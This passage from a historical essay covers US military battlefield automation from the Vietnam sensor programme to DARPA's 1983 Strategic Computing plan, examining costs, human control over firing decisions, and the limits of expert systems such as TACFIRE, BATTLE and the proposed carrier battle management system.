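John Stennis, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, promised Proxmire answers. In November 1970 a subcommittee chaired by Howard Cannon, with Goldwater and Daniel Inouye as its other members, met for three days behind closed doors. The Oregon Daily Emerald quoted the testimony at length to mock it, so the passages it chose probably show the witnesses at their worst.

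Officers put several sensors on the table, and the devices beeped at the disturbance in the room. Goldwater thought the system might prove one of the greatest advances in warfare since gunpowder. Witnesses said sensors had helped at Khe Sanh and given other bases early warning of attack. General Williamson recalled a night when the defenders of one camp killed 78 attackers and the cooks still served a hot breakfast on time. These accounts are good evidence for using sensors around a camp, where anyone approaching at night is probably hostile, but much weaker evidence for using them where civilians live and travel.

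The senators also wanted to know what the programme had cost. The published figures differ by far more than ordinary accounting errors would explain, mainly because people were counting different things:

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| $1.535 billion | DMS | Research and purchases that DMS could trace for fiscal 1967 to 1970, without some ammunition, operating costs and construction |
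| $1.685 billion | Stennis | His upper limit for the cost up to 1970, with no breakdown in the *Emerald*'s account |
| About $2 billion | Proxmire | Research, purchases, ammunition for testing and money from other budgets |
| $3.25 billion | The subcommittee | Money appropriated for the programme, some of it still unspent |
| $20 billion | *Business Week* | A forecast of what costs might reach over the next decade |

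Stennis's figure and the subcommittee's can both be right, because Congress may appropriate money years before the Pentagon spends it. Ammunition also made the total harder to determine. When Laird cut the programme's purchases for fiscal 1969 from the requested $691 million to $524 million, about three-quarters of the saving came from buying fewer of one type of mine. The services also bought ammunition for the sensor barrier from their ordinary ammunition budgets, and those purchases did not count towards the programme.

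Proxmire was less reliable on how fast the cost was growing. He told the Senate that research spending had risen more than 25-fold in a year, from $3.5 million to $82.8 million. But the first figure was one agency's budget for sensor studies, while the second covered research by all the services and agencies. DMS put the total for all of them at $75.8 million in the first year, which makes the rise about 9 per cent. Purchases did grow sharply, from $192.6 million in fiscal 1967 to $524 million in fiscal 1969, but they had fallen to an estimated $214.1 million by the year he spoke.

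These numbers also make the $20 billion forecast look doubtful. Research and purchases for fiscal 1970 came to $293 million, and ten years at that rate would cost about $3 billion. The services would have had to equip whole armies with sensors and computers to reach $20 billion. Proxmire presented such an expansion as a possibility, and that possibility was a fair reason to ask about the services' plans. The Army dismissed the estimate as "without credence" but, according to the Oregon Daily Emerald, offered no full estimate of its own.

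### Deane's answer about civilians

Major General John Deane, another witness, addressed how the sensors could distinguish enemies from anyone else. The Oregon Daily Emerald quotes him as saying that the only way to know from the sensors themselves was to hear voices over a microphone and work out from the conversation that they belonged to the enemy. Otherwise, commanders had to use their judgement and their knowledge of where friendly forces were. He said of the commanders he had known that he thought "if they had doubts, they would not fire".

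Deane's reply was more candid than the *Emerald*'s tone suggests. He admitted the limits of the equipment and, like Westmoreland, left the decision with an officer. Some procedures, such as the embassy's checks for friendly patrols in Laos, matched his account.

Knowing where friendly troops are only helps a commander avoid shooting his own side. He still cannot tell whether the people walking past a sensor are soldiers or villagers, which was Proxmire's question. Many of the sensors picked up only vibrations. Microphones could help only if the people were talking and someone who understood the language was listening. Kinnard had complained in 1969 that the Army often lacked interrogators with good enough Vietnamese, and listeners would have needed the same skill.

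American commanders also regularly fired when they were unsure a target was there. In "harassing and interdiction" fire, artillery shelled places where the enemy might be, without anyone having seen a target. Witnesses at the hearings praised the sensors for making this fire more accurate. They may well have been right, since a sensor signal is a better reason to shoot than a guess from a map.

The need for speed made restraint harder. Westmoreland's plan removed the troops who held an enemy in place, so a target could escape if the guns did not hit it at once. In the fifteen minutes a commander might spend finding out who had set off a sensor, a company on foot could walk half a mile. A person still made the decision to fire, but hesitating was more likely to let the target escape. Deane's answer does not work for mines, because no commander decides whether one goes off.

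The system's terminology could also hide errors. When the subcommittee's investigator asked Major Jerry Hudson about false alarms, Hudson replied, perhaps jokingly, that the term had been "stricken from the vocabulary" in favour of "non-targetable activation". Unlike "false alarm", the new term implies only that there was nothing worth shooting at, not that the equipment or its operator was mistaken.

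### War without soldiers and the ten-year forecast

General Williamson told the subcommittee that the Army was making unusual efforts to keep young Americans from having to fight "toe-to-toe, eyeball-to-eyeball, or even rifle-to-rifle" against an enemy who might outnumber them. This was the most attractive part of the plan. The Oregon Daily Emerald recognized the appeal but disliked it. It suggested that if everyone watched the war on television, soldiers would differ from the public only in where their screens were. It granted that a war between machines would be a good replacement for one between people, but in Vietnam the electronics were being used against guerrillas.

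Some researchers wanted to send unmanned vehicles forward in place of soldiers, whereas Westmoreland's machines had mostly been meant to detect targets for distant guns. In early 1970 Eberhardt Rechtin, the director of the Pentagon agency later called DARPA, expected to have within two years an unmanned helicopter that could find targets for artillery. By 1988 the idea was the subject of a book, *War Without Men* by Steven Shaker and Alan Wise, which surveyed military robots. Its title went further than Westmoreland, whose plan had kept mobile infantry and left a commander in charge.

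Westmoreland had said that, with a cooperative effort, "no more than 10 years" should separate the Army from the automated battlefield, which meant October 1979. His forecast was most accurate about weapons, since laser-guided bombs were already in use when he spoke and made a first-shot hit much more likely. He was wrong about troops, since planners in the late 1970s still worried that NATO had too few in Central Europe. By 1979, no one had continuous surveillance of a whole battlefield, and the Army's computers for artillery and headquarters were still in development or only beginning to reach units.

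Westmoreland's own historical examples should have made him more cautious. He compared the sensors of 1969 with the British tanks at Cambrai in 1917 and an Army helicopter of the 1950s, both early versions of technologies that later changed warfare. The helicopter led to the division that Kinnard took to Vietnam in 1965 after roughly a decade, but the German armoured offensives of 1939 and 1940 came more than twenty years after Cambrai. At that slower pace, the automated battlefield would have arrived around 1990.

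Westmoreland's plan depended on sensors, radios, computers and guns from many separate projects working together, whereas the tank and the helicopter had been useful before everything else around them changed. *Product Engineering* reported that the House Appropriations Committee, normally friendly to the military, had criticised all three services in 1969 for developing computerised command systems that duplicated one another and were incompatible.

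## Computers for artillery and ground commanders

Specialists inside the Army were less hopeful than Westmoreland. Five months before his speech, the US Army Advanced Materiel Concepts Agency's *Automated Intelligence for the Tactical Army, 1980/90* (1969) presented a working group's views on how far computers might take over the work of intelligence officers. The group thought software to help an analyst already existed and much better software could arrive within ten years. But it called a system in which people only spot-checked the computer "very far away", and doubted that even a concentrated effort would produce one in twenty years. Nobody had been able to clearly define the mental process that led an intelligence officer to the right conclusion.

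Aiming a howitzer is mostly arithmetic, and the Army already had a small computer for it, called FADAC. In the late 1960s, the Army began replacing FADAC with a more ambitious system.

### TACFIRE and the path of a fire request

The new system was TACFIRE, the Tactical Fire Direction System. Artillery crews usually cannot see their targets. An observer near the front reports the target, and a fire direction centre further back calculates how to aim the guns, allowing for distance, height, wind, air temperature and the wear on each barrel. At a range of 10 kilometres, a one-degree error in direction puts a shell about 175 metres to one side.

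Suppose an observer sees a dozen enemy trucks halted at a crossroads. He enters their position and description into a portable message device, which transmits a request for fire as a short burst of radio data. At the artillery battalion's fire direction centre, the computer checks the position against the boundaries and no-fire areas that the staff has stored. It then applies the commander's guidance to propose which battery should fire, with what kind of shell and how many volleys, and it calculates the aim. The fire direction officer can accept, change or refuse the proposal. If he accepts, the computer sends the firing data to a display at the battery, where the crews set their guns. The observer watches the shells land and sends back corrections.

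People could therefore intervene at several points. A fire support officer with the infantry or tanks could cancel the request or pass the target to mortars or aircraft. The fire direction officer had to release the mission, and anyone who saw a danger to friendly troops could call a halt to the firing. On the scale of automation used earlier, TACFIRE drafted the order and sent it after approval. The fire direction officer's control was limited mainly because he had not seen the trucks himself. He also worked from a proposal shaped by guidance that somebody had typed in earlier, perhaps before the battle changed.

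The Army finished developing TACFIRE in January 1978, after more than ten years. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, advised the Pentagon not to start full production yet. According to GAO's *Review of Army's Efforts To Develop TACFIRE* (1978), the system still had problems with its communications, maintenance, equipment and software. The auditors counted at least 27 faults in its compiler, the program that turns a programmer's instructions into ones the machine can run. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a correctly written program. The Army was also planning to replace some components with newer ones, so troops would receive different equipment from that used in the latest operational test.

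Programmers had to rewrite TACFIRE's programs for planning nuclear fire after American nuclear doctrine changed in July 1977, but by June 1978 they had not begun. TACFIRE would have kept applying the old doctrine until the new code was finished and tested, whereas an officer could start following the new doctrine the day he learned of it.

The Army fielded TACFIRE anyway and then tried to modernise it in stages. GAO's *Evaluation of the Army's Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System* (1981) supported that approach but called for a sounder basis for judging its cost. By the time of GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1987), TACFIRE was becoming obsolete, having been finished for about as long as it had taken to develop. Its successor was running three years late for light divisions and five years late for heavy ones. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1989) described an Army plan to give the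 light divisions an improved, lighter TACFIRE in the meantime.

### Assault Breaker's eleven steps

TACFIRE helped guns hit targets that an observer could see. NATO expected Soviet tank divisions to attack in waves in a European war, with the later waves ready to advance through any gap the first made. Without nuclear weapons, NATO could attack the later waves only with piloted aircraft, which would have to fly through strong air defences.

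Assault Breaker, which DARPA began in 1978, tested whether missiles could hit tanks from a safe distance. The idea came from Leland Strom, a radar specialist at the agency, who suggested in 1975 that one radar could track both the tanks and the missile and steer the missile towards the tanks. The scheme linked many parts that nobody had proved in combat. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history written for DARPA, reports that the agency's director, Robert Fossum, thought it "fragile" but approved it because it promised a large improvement against the Soviet tank threat.

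GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) divided an attack by ground-launched missile into eleven steps:

1. An aircraft flying behind the front searches enemy territory with its radar.
2. It transmits the radar data to a ground station.
3. Computers and staff at the station look for possible targets.
4. The commander decides whether to attack.
5. A crew launches the missile.
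6. The missile flies towards the target area.
7. The radar follows both the missile and the moving tanks.
8. The missile receives updated positions.
9. It releases its submunitions, the small weapons packed inside it.
10. Each submunition searches for a vehicle.
11. It attacks the vehicle it has found.

Steps 7 and 8 updated the information because the tanks kept moving while the missile flew. The length of the chain was also a problem. If each step works nine times in ten and failures are independent, all eleven steps work only 31 per cent of the time. For the attack to succeed nine times in ten, each step has to work about 99 per cent of the time.

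At step 4 a commander decided to attack a column, but the submunitions selected the individual vehicles without further human approval. One type glided over a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide and perhaps several kilometres long, scanning from side to side until its seeker detected something that resembled a tank, and then steered into it.

This arrangement made it important to know what was in the column. The radar detected movement but could not distinguish tanks from less valuable vehicles. According to GAO, an Army and Air Force working group warned in June 1980 that this gap could jeopardise the whole concept. A few years earlier, Air Force crews demonstrating a different radar aircraft in Europe had noticed that it could pick up traffic on the autobahn. In wartime, the roads behind a Soviet advance might well have carried civilians too.

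### What the tests covered, and what the services built

DARPA used competing contractors for most of the major parts and tested the parts separately before combining them. Submunitions with seekers that used very short radio waves did badly in drop tests, and the agency stopped work on them in late 1980. Infrared seekers, which detect the heat of an engine, did better. The last trials took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in late 1982. After several failures, one missile released five infrared submunitions over five parked tanks, and each hit a different tank.

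That was an impressive shot, but the trials had not put the whole chain together:

| Steps | Coverage in the tests |
|---|---|
| Search and transmission (1–2) | Two competing radars flew on F-111 aircraft, but a ground radar stood in for them in the final shots |
| Finding targets and deciding (3–4) | The test plan called for simulation |
| Launch, flight and release (5–9) | Both types of missile reached the accuracy that DARPA wanted |
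| Search and attack (10–11) | The gliding submunitions hit five stationary tanks, and a cheaper type called SKEET hit none in the final tests |

The part that most resembled battle management was therefore tested the least. GAO had warned in 1981 that nobody had defined how command and control would work, and that secure data links fast enough for moving targets did not exist. The Army had also complained that the test conditions were too easy, with none of the jamming or deception a Soviet army would attempt.

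DARPA did have a separate project for step 3. Malcolm Currie, then the Pentagon's research chief, had worried that the services had no good way to combine the intelligence they collected. A review found more than fifty studies of the problem but no systematic attempt to build a solution. In 1977 DARPA started BETA, a computer system that compared reports from radars, radio intercepts and other sources to find those that described the same target. For example, if a radar detected eight vehicles in a wood and a receiver located a busy transmitter in the same place, the two reports together would suggest a headquarters.

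BETA worked in trials, but its schedule never matched Assault Breaker's, and Van Atta and colleagues record that DARPA never joined the two. The Army and the Air Force also wanted different things from BETA. William Perry, who succeeded Currie, let them develop two systems instead of forcing them to agree on one. The BETA prototype stayed in Europe, and a system developed from it was for many years the only automated way to combine intelligence there.

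The early estimate for fielding Assault Breaker was $5.3 billion, including about $130 million for the demonstration, but it is a poor guide to the true cost. Most of the money was for a new Army missile that would also carry nuclear warheads, so not all of it should be counted toward Assault Breaker. The estimate also covered only five radars, and the Pentagon's preliminary studies suggested that many more might be needed.

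The Army and Air Force never bought the complete system. Missiles that could stop tanks far behind the front weakened the case for more tanks and fighter-bombers, which the two services wanted more than the missiles. A senior Army general told a DARPA manager in 1978 that the Army did not like missiles. The Air Force preferred to find and attack distant targets itself. Van Atta and colleagues also give a technical reason that seems at least as strong, which is that five hits on parked tanks might satisfy researchers but were a weak basis for reorganising an army.

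Parts of the project survived. The radar became JSTARS, a surveillance system on a converted Boeing 707, which made its first full test flight in December 1988. Two of these aircraft went to the Gulf War of 1991 while still in development. At Khafji they detected about 80 Iraqi vehicles approaching the town, and other aircraft stopped them. But in 2003 JSTARS still could not send new target positions to a missile in flight, which Strom's original idea had depended on.

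### How BATTLE matched weapons to targets

Marine Corps fire control officers tracked friendly and enemy movements, ranked targets, and decided which guns should fire at each one, with what ammunition and for how many volleys. *Knowledge Engineering for the Marine Artillery Consultant Decision Aid* (1985), a report by the contractor JAYCOR to the Naval Research Laboratory, described their workload as varying greatly. The laboratory wanted a program to help at the busiest times, even if it did some tasks less well than the officer.

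BATTLE was an expert system that went beyond TACFIRE by weighing many weapons and targets at once. According to *Decision support system for fire support command and control*, it was designed to use data from forward observers with digital terminals and to produce recommendations for the Marines' planned fire and air support system. The officer still made the firing decisions. The Intelligence Research & Development Council's *Artificial Intelligence Steering Group Meeting Minutes* (1984) adds that BATTLE could also warn him about weaknesses in a plan he had made himself. Using it this way offers some protection against automation bias, because the officer has to think about the problem before seeing the computer's assessment.

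James Slagle and Henry Hamburger, two of the laboratory's researchers, described the method in *An expert system for a resource allocation problem*. BATTLE first estimated how effective each weapon would be against each target, using a network of calculations that a specialist had built in advance. Some parts of the network combined facts by simple logic, such as requiring a target to be in range and a gun to have ammunition. Others adjusted probabilities as evidence arrived, or used formulas that the specialist supplied.

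If information was missing, BATTLE chose which question to put to the user by dividing the likely importance of each answer by the difficulty of getting it. For example, if learning whether the enemy had dug in had an importance of 6 and a difficulty of 2, that question would score 3. Identifying the exact unit, with an importance of 8 and a difficulty of 8, would score only 1. BATTLE would therefore prompt the user about digging in, although the unit's identity mattered more. A busy officer would then spend less time entering information.

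The second stage was to choose the best combination of weapons and targets. BATTLE looked for the plan with the largest expected reduction in the value of the enemy's targets. In a simple version, the score of a plan is

Σ value of target × (1 − probability that every shot at it fails)

added up over all the targets. Imagine a howitzer battery and a mortar platoon, each able to fire once, and two targets: a rocket launcher and a command post. The chances of destroying them are invented:

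| Weapon | Rocket launcher | Command post |
|---|---|---|
| Howitzers | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Mortars | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If both weapons fire at the launcher, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, assuming that one failure does not make the other more likely. The launcher is therefore destroyed with probability 0.9. If both fire at the command post, the probability is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. Let the launcher be worth 100 points. The four possible plans then have these scores, depending on the value an officer assigns to the command post:

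| Plan | Post worth 20 | Post worth 100 | Post worth 200 | Post worth 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the launcher | 90 (best) | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Howitzers at the launcher, mortars at the post | 88 | 120 (best) | 160 | 240 |
| Mortars at the launcher, howitzers at the post | 62 | 110 | 170 (best) | 290 |
| Both at the post | 15 | 76 | 152 | 304 (best) |

Every plan is best in one of the columns, although the guns and their accuracy stay the same. The best plan changes when the post's value passes 25, 150 and 312.5 points. A small mistake in the value does little harm near these thresholds. With the post worth 160 points, for example, the best two plans score 146 and 144. But if the post is worth 20 points and somebody enters 400, both weapons fire at it and gain 15 points instead of the 90 available.

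Whoever sets the values has therefore made much of the decision before the program runs. These values are judgements about the battle. A command post may be worth little if the enemy is already retreating, but a great deal an hour before an attack. The score also includes only what its designer chose to count, so in this example a village beside the command post has no effect on the answer.

Four plans are easy to compare by hand, but eight weapons and ten targets allow 100 million plans even if every weapon has to fire. BATTLE avoided examining all of them by arranging the choices as a tree and skipping branches that could not contain the best plan. In the example, with the post worth 100 points, suppose the program has already found the plan that scores 120. It next considers firing the howitzers at the post, which gains 60. The mortars could add at most 50, by firing at the launcher. The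 total cannot exceed 110, so the program can discard both plans that begin this way without calculating either score.

Better rules for guiding the search cut the time for one allocation from more than 45 minutes to less than a second, according to the Intelligence Research & Development Council. The speedup turned a research exercise into something a gunner might use. *Decision support system for fire support command and control* reports that the search found the best plan overall. The developers also added a timer that stopped the search after a set period and displayed the best plan found so far, which might not be the best overall.

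JAYCOR openly described an error in an earlier version of the program. The developers had changed the formula for a weapon's effectiveness but left old numbers in its tables. As a result, one exponent was always above 80, when it should have been much smaller, and the answers varied wildly. For example, 0.95 raised to the power of 8 is 0.66, but raised to the power of 80 it is less than 0.02. The developers noticed the error because the results looked strange. A subtler one might have produced a plausible but wrong recommendation, and an officer under fire could not have checked the formula.

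Marines tried the software during its development, and the programmers changed or removed the parts they disliked. One popular addition was a coloured map with lines joining weapons to targets, which newcomers found much easier to follow than columns of figures. Researchers demonstrated the earlier version to senior officials, including the Chief of Naval Research in September 1983. The Marines' trials helped make the program usable, but they could not show whether its advice would improve the shooting in a battle.

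### AirLand Battle Management and the fear of central control

AirLand Battle Management was meant to take on more of the work of command than any of these projects. It was the land counterpart of the carrier system in DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, and its intended users were the staff of an Army corps, a force of several divisions. AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army adopted in 1982, called for fighting the enemy's leading troops while also striking the forces behind them, which Assault Breaker had been designed to stop. The computer was to help the staff prepare courses of action, compare them and turn the chosen one into a detailed plan. DARPA and the Army built a prototype, but it had not become a standard tool for corps headquarters by 1990.

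The task was far harder than BATTLE's because there are too many ways of moving a corps for a program to list, unlike the ways of pairing two weapons with two targets. A plan also needs routes, fuel and timings, and its value depends on how the enemy reacts. Developers therefore had to write down reasoning that experienced officers could not fully describe, the same difficulty that the Army's working group had met in 1969.

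A corps staff had more time than a gunner. The 1969 group noted that a division planned 24 hours ahead and a corps five days, so officers could question a computer's plan before acting on it. But a thorough check would have meant repeating much of the staff work the computer was supposed to save.

Some officers feared that such systems would shift too many decisions to headquarters. This had already happened in Vietnam, for example at the sensor centre that General Jones had criticised. The objection became stronger under the new doctrine, which called for junior commanders to use their initiative when a plan broke down or they lost contact with their superiors. Westmoreland had wanted commanders to see the battlefield down to single platoons, which might tempt generals to direct those platoons themselves.

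Supporters of automation could reply that the same doctrine also demanded synchronisation, with artillery, aircraft and ground troops acting together at the right moment. That takes a great deal of calculation and coordination, and a headquarters that finishes its plan sooner leaves its subordinates more time to make their own. The argument is convincing for calculation and paperwork, but what a general does with a detailed live picture once the fighting starts depends more on habits of command than on software.

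The clearest practical dispute about control was between the Army and the Air Force. In 1981 GAO reported that Army officials did not want their missiles to depend on an Air Force radar that might be busy elsewhere when they needed it. They hoped to use the Army's own helicopter-borne radar as well, but the Pentagon cancelled it. In 1984 the two services' chiefs of staff agreed that the Air Force would fly JSTARS and provide dedicated support to ground commanders. This addressed the Army's objection in principle, but the Army still had to rely on the Air Force to provide that support.

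Officers also had reason to be cautious about the computers' reliability. At a 1985 exercise in North Carolina, Colonel Bruce Jensen, an Army communications officer, found an old colleague, by then a civilian technician, working inside the computer of a truck-mounted telephone switch. Jensen wrote in *Corps Area Communications Support of FM 100-5 (Operations) Doctrine* (1986) that such technicians went on almost every long deployment to keep the Army's computers working. Signal units arrived ten days to two weeks before the headquarters staff, mainly because old and new equipment had to work together through converters. He did not expect the Army's communications to catch up with its doctrine before 1992.

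Jensen wanted the Army to base its purchases on realistic exercises, so that commanders' needs would come before engineers' enthusiasm. He was also thinking of the rapid deployment force that President Carter had announced for the Persian Gulf in 1980. He asked, "Will Federal Express be available in the Persian Gulf?" because the technicians in North Carolina relied on spare parts shipped from the factory.

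## DARPA's 1983 plan for a carrier battle management system

AirLand Battle Management was an offshoot of a naval project. In its Strategic Computing plan of 28 October 1983, DARPA proposed a computer to help the commander of a carrier battle group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) throughout an engagement. The Pentagon's existing systems supplied commanders with data, but DARPA knew of none that directly helped them think up options or weigh uncertain results against conflicting goals.

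### How Cooper and Kahn sold the programme

The programme originated in 1981, when Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, told the agency's new director, Robert Cooper, that American computer science needed far more research funding. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and later stopped paying for, describes the two years of argument that followed.

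In the autumn of 1981 Japan unveiled its Fifth Generation programme, a large investment in supercomputers and artificial intelligence. The programme gave Kahn and Cooper a good reason to ask Congress for money, though Cooper came to doubt that it was a major threat. In his first proposal, in September 1982, Kahn warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on some kinds of artificial intelligence. He asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and expected only one or two military applications to make much progress in that time.

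Cooper sounded out members of Congress in private and concluded that they would want to know what they were buying, so he wanted named products with dates and milestones. Kahn thought nobody could honestly promise these for frontier research, and said it was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find. He wanted to fund better chips, computer designs and software, and trusted that uses would follow. Cooper wanted to choose demanding uses first and have researchers build what those uses required.

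Kahn's approach gave Congress no way to tell whether the money was well spent, and Cooper's required engineers to design systems around components that nobody had yet invented.

Cooper won the argument over presentation. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip-design specialist who had just arrived from Xerox, rewrite the plan with a small team. According to the Good Science Project, the DARPA manager Clinton Kelly helped define its three applications. These were a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for combat pilots for the Air Force, and the carrier system for the Navy. Kahn found the new version "inflammatory" but agreed to supply its timetables on condition that it named no author.

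The budget was closer to Kahn's priorities. DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million, and gave a breakdown for the first three:

| | Fiscal 1984 to 1986 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Military applications | $48 million | 16 per cent |
| Basic computing technology | $159 million | 54 per cent |
| Shared equipment and services | $79 million | 27 per cent |
| Programme support | $9 million | 3 per cent |

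Cooper used three machines to sell the programme, but they were initially to receive less than a sixth of its money. Applications were due to take a larger share late in the decade.

### What the computer would do and what the commander would decide

DARPA described the carrier system as a cycle that would repeat as long as the fighting lasted. The table lists each function and its place on the six-step scale from displaying information to acting alone.

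| Function | What the computer would do | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the battle area | Show both sides' forces, electronic warfare, the strike plan and the weather | Display |
| Enemy intent | List what the enemy may be trying to do, rank the guesses by likelihood and explain the ranking | Recommend |
| Courses of action | Generate options from past experience and knowledge of both forces | Recommend |
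| Simulation | Project a likely outcome for each option, using a very fast rule-based model | Recommend |
| Evaluation | Compare the outcomes by protection of the group, damage to the enemy and the rules of engagement | Recommend |
| Choice | Nothing, because the commander chooses | None |
| Operation plan | Write out the chosen option in detail | Draft the order |
| Distribution | Send the operation plan to the forces concerned | Send it after approval |
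| Monitoring | Compare events with the simulation and identify any need to replan | Recommend |
| Learning | Change its own rules after each phase of the engagement | Act alone |

DARPA's description left the central decision to the commander, whereas for defence against nuclear missiles the agency expected to rely almost completely on automated systems. The description did not make clear, however, exactly what the commander would approve. Once he had selected a course of action, the computer would "prepare and disseminate" the operation plan, and DARPA mentioned no second approval of the finished text. A commander might therefore agree to "intercept with fighters" without reading the part of the plan that left one of his escorts undefended. The Navy could have added a step at which an officer read and released the orders, but this would have taken up some of the time the machine was meant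 to save.

The plan delegated more to the computer in learning than in any other function, although learning did not involve sending orders. DARPA wrote that the computer would alter its expert system "in the light of empirical results" and did not mention anyone checking the changes. The altered rules would affect every later guess about the enemy and every later recommendation.

### Six aircraft approaching the carrier

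A hypothetical example shows how these functions would work together. Radar picks up six unidentified aircraft 300 nautical miles north of the carrier, flying towards it at 480 knots, or eight nautical miles a minute. The aircraft are most likely a type that can launch missiles from 150 nautical miles, so the commander has almost 19 minutes before they are in range.

The computer adds the aircraft to its picture and considers what they may be doing. Most earlier flights of this kind were reconnaissance, so it puts the chance of reconnaissance at 70 per cent and of an attack at 30 per cent. It then generates three courses of action and simulates each one:

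| Course of action | Chance that a ship is hit if this is an attack | Overall chance that a ship is hit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fighters near the carrier | 40 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Send four fighters to identify the aircraft | 20 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Fire long-range missiles at once | 10 per cent | 3 per cent |

Firing at once protects the ships best, but it has a 70 per cent chance of killing crews who came only to observe, and peacetime rules of engagement would normally forbid it. DARPA listed those rules among the criteria for comparing outcomes, alongside protecting the group and damaging the enemy. If the programmer treats them as an absolute limit, the third option, firing at once, is ruled out. If he instead gives them a score and adds it to the others, a high enough value for the carrier can outweigh them, just as the value of a command post could change BATTLE's choice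 of target. DARPA did not specify which method it intended.

Under DARPA's 1983 proposal, the commander sends the fighters and the computer writes the operation plan, which covers the fighters' course and height, where a tanker aircraft will refuel them and which ships will switch off their radars. The computer then sends out the plan and compares events with its simulation. In the simulation, 80 per cent of reconnaissance aircraft turn away by the time they are 200 miles out, while attackers never do.

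Twelve and a half minutes after the first detection, the six aircraft cross the 200-mile line without turning. The chance of an attack is now

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.68

The computer reports that an attack is now the more likely explanation and starts the cycle again. The commander has about six minutes left. He could question the 80 per cent figure on which the new warning depends, but in that time he also has to decide whether to fire.

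At 160 miles the aircraft turn for home. The computer then revises its rules to allow for reconnaissance flights coming that close, so it will rate the next such flight as less of a threat. An enemy planning an attack could exploit this by flying several harmless missions first. Human officers can be fooled the same way, but the computer would lower its threat rating without alerting anyone. Having an intelligence officer review each new rule would be a simple protection.

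### Twenty thousand rules and ten billion instructions a second

DARPA attached numbers to these ambitions, as Cooper had wanted. Where the plan also gave a figure for the technology of 1983, the gap was large:

| | Target | In 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the expert system | About 20,000 rules | About 2,000 rules on average |
| Speed for the expert system | 10 billion instructions a second | 30 to 40 million on the most powerful conventional computers |
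| Spoken language | Sentences from any speaker, with a vocabulary of up to 10,000 words, by fiscal 1992 | No figure given |
| Written language | About 15,000 words | No figure given |

The computer had to become at least 250 times faster. DARPA expected conventional machines, which carry out one instruction after another, to improve by 20 to 30 per cent a year at most. At that rate a 250-fold gain would take 21 to 30 years, but the plan's timetables ended in 1993. DARPA therefore pursued parallel computers, which divide a job among many processors, and aimed for machines with 1,000 of them.

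Reasoning is harder to divide among processors than a task such as radar signal processing. A parallel machine can check many unrelated rules at once, but a rule that depends on another's conclusion has to wait for it. DARPA admitted that practical experience with parallel machines was still very limited.

DARPA estimated that understanding speech from any speaker, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would take about 20 billion instructions a second, twice its figure for the tactical expert system. Speech was also the easiest target to give up, because an admiral could have used a keyboard or had an assistant type. DARPA probably included it to push speech research forward, since every application in the plan was partly meant to advance research.

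DARPA acknowledged that the slowest part of building an expert system was getting specialists to put their knowledge into words and then converting it into a form a computer could use. Faster hardware would not speed up this work. At an assumed rate of ten tested rules per working day, a team would need about eight years to finish 20,000 rules. By then, some of the ships and weapons described in the early rules would have changed. DARPA hoped to shorten the job with software that could take knowledge directly from experts and documents, but that software was itself a research project.

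The dates in the timetables also deserve some caution. Roland and Shiman report that Kahn asked specialists to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with enough funding, and told them to be ambitious but realistic. Most of them were researchers DARPA already supported. They knew the subject better than anyone, but many could expect to benefit if Congress found the forecasts attractive.

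### Would an expert system have saved the radar?

DARPA's best example in support of expert systems was a radar that kept tracking the middle of a group of four aircraft after they had split up. DARPA inferred that such problems would be easier to deal with in an expert system, because people could change its rules quickly.

This is partly right. If an officer at the radar site could add a rule, writing the correction would take less time and nobody would have to fly it out from home. But someone would still have to work out what had gone wrong and check that the fix did not disrupt the tracking of ordinary formations. Skipping that test would be risky, and if each site wrote its own rules, neighbouring radars might soon behave differently.

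More fundamentally, the fault seems to have been in the tracking, before any tactical reasoning began. When four aircraft spread out evenly, a tracker that follows the middle of the group reports one object where there is only empty sky. An expert system receiving these reports might contain the rule "if a group splits up, track each aircraft separately", but the rule would never apply because the tracker has not reported a split. Engineers would first have to make the tracker keep the four echoes apart, which could mean rewriting the same kind of software that took several days to fix.

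DARPA also called such systems "adaptive", but the program in this story would repeat the same mistake until somebody edited it. The enemy found the radar's weakness because he owned the same radar. If he had captured an expert system instead, its readable rules and explanations would have made a weakness easier to find.

DARPA cited successes in fields such as medical diagnosis, the evaluation of oil wells and locomotive maintenance, where no enemy would study the program and try to mislead it. It also cited the analysis of electronic warfare signals, which is a closer match to battle management because an enemy does try to deceive the analyst, but the plan did not describe how well that program coped with deception.

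The argument is stronger for the carrier system than for the radar, because much of the carrier system's work would start from facts that people or other machines had already established, such as a ship's type or an aircraft's speed. If an enemy began attacking at 380 knots instead of 450, an officer could change one number in a rule.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's research chief, asked the Defense Science Board for a second opinion in January 1983, while Kahn was still redrafting his proposal. The board, a panel of outside advisers, set up a task force under Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who used computers in his research. The task force was not entirely independent of DARPA. Roland and Shiman record that Cooper paid for it from the agency's budget, partly to win support inside the Pentagon, and that a DARPA manager served as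 its executive secretary.

The Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) named seven uses as having the highest military payoff: simulating warfare, battle management, electronic warfare, autonomous vehicles, missile defence, the pilot's assistant and logistics. It called DARPA "absolutely right" to drive the research with three specific problems, as Cooper had insisted.

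The task force was blunter than DARPA about how far the technology had to go. It compared a laboratory demonstration with a system on which lives depended:

| | Rules | Time allowed for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | 100 | One day |
| Life or death | 10,000 | One second |

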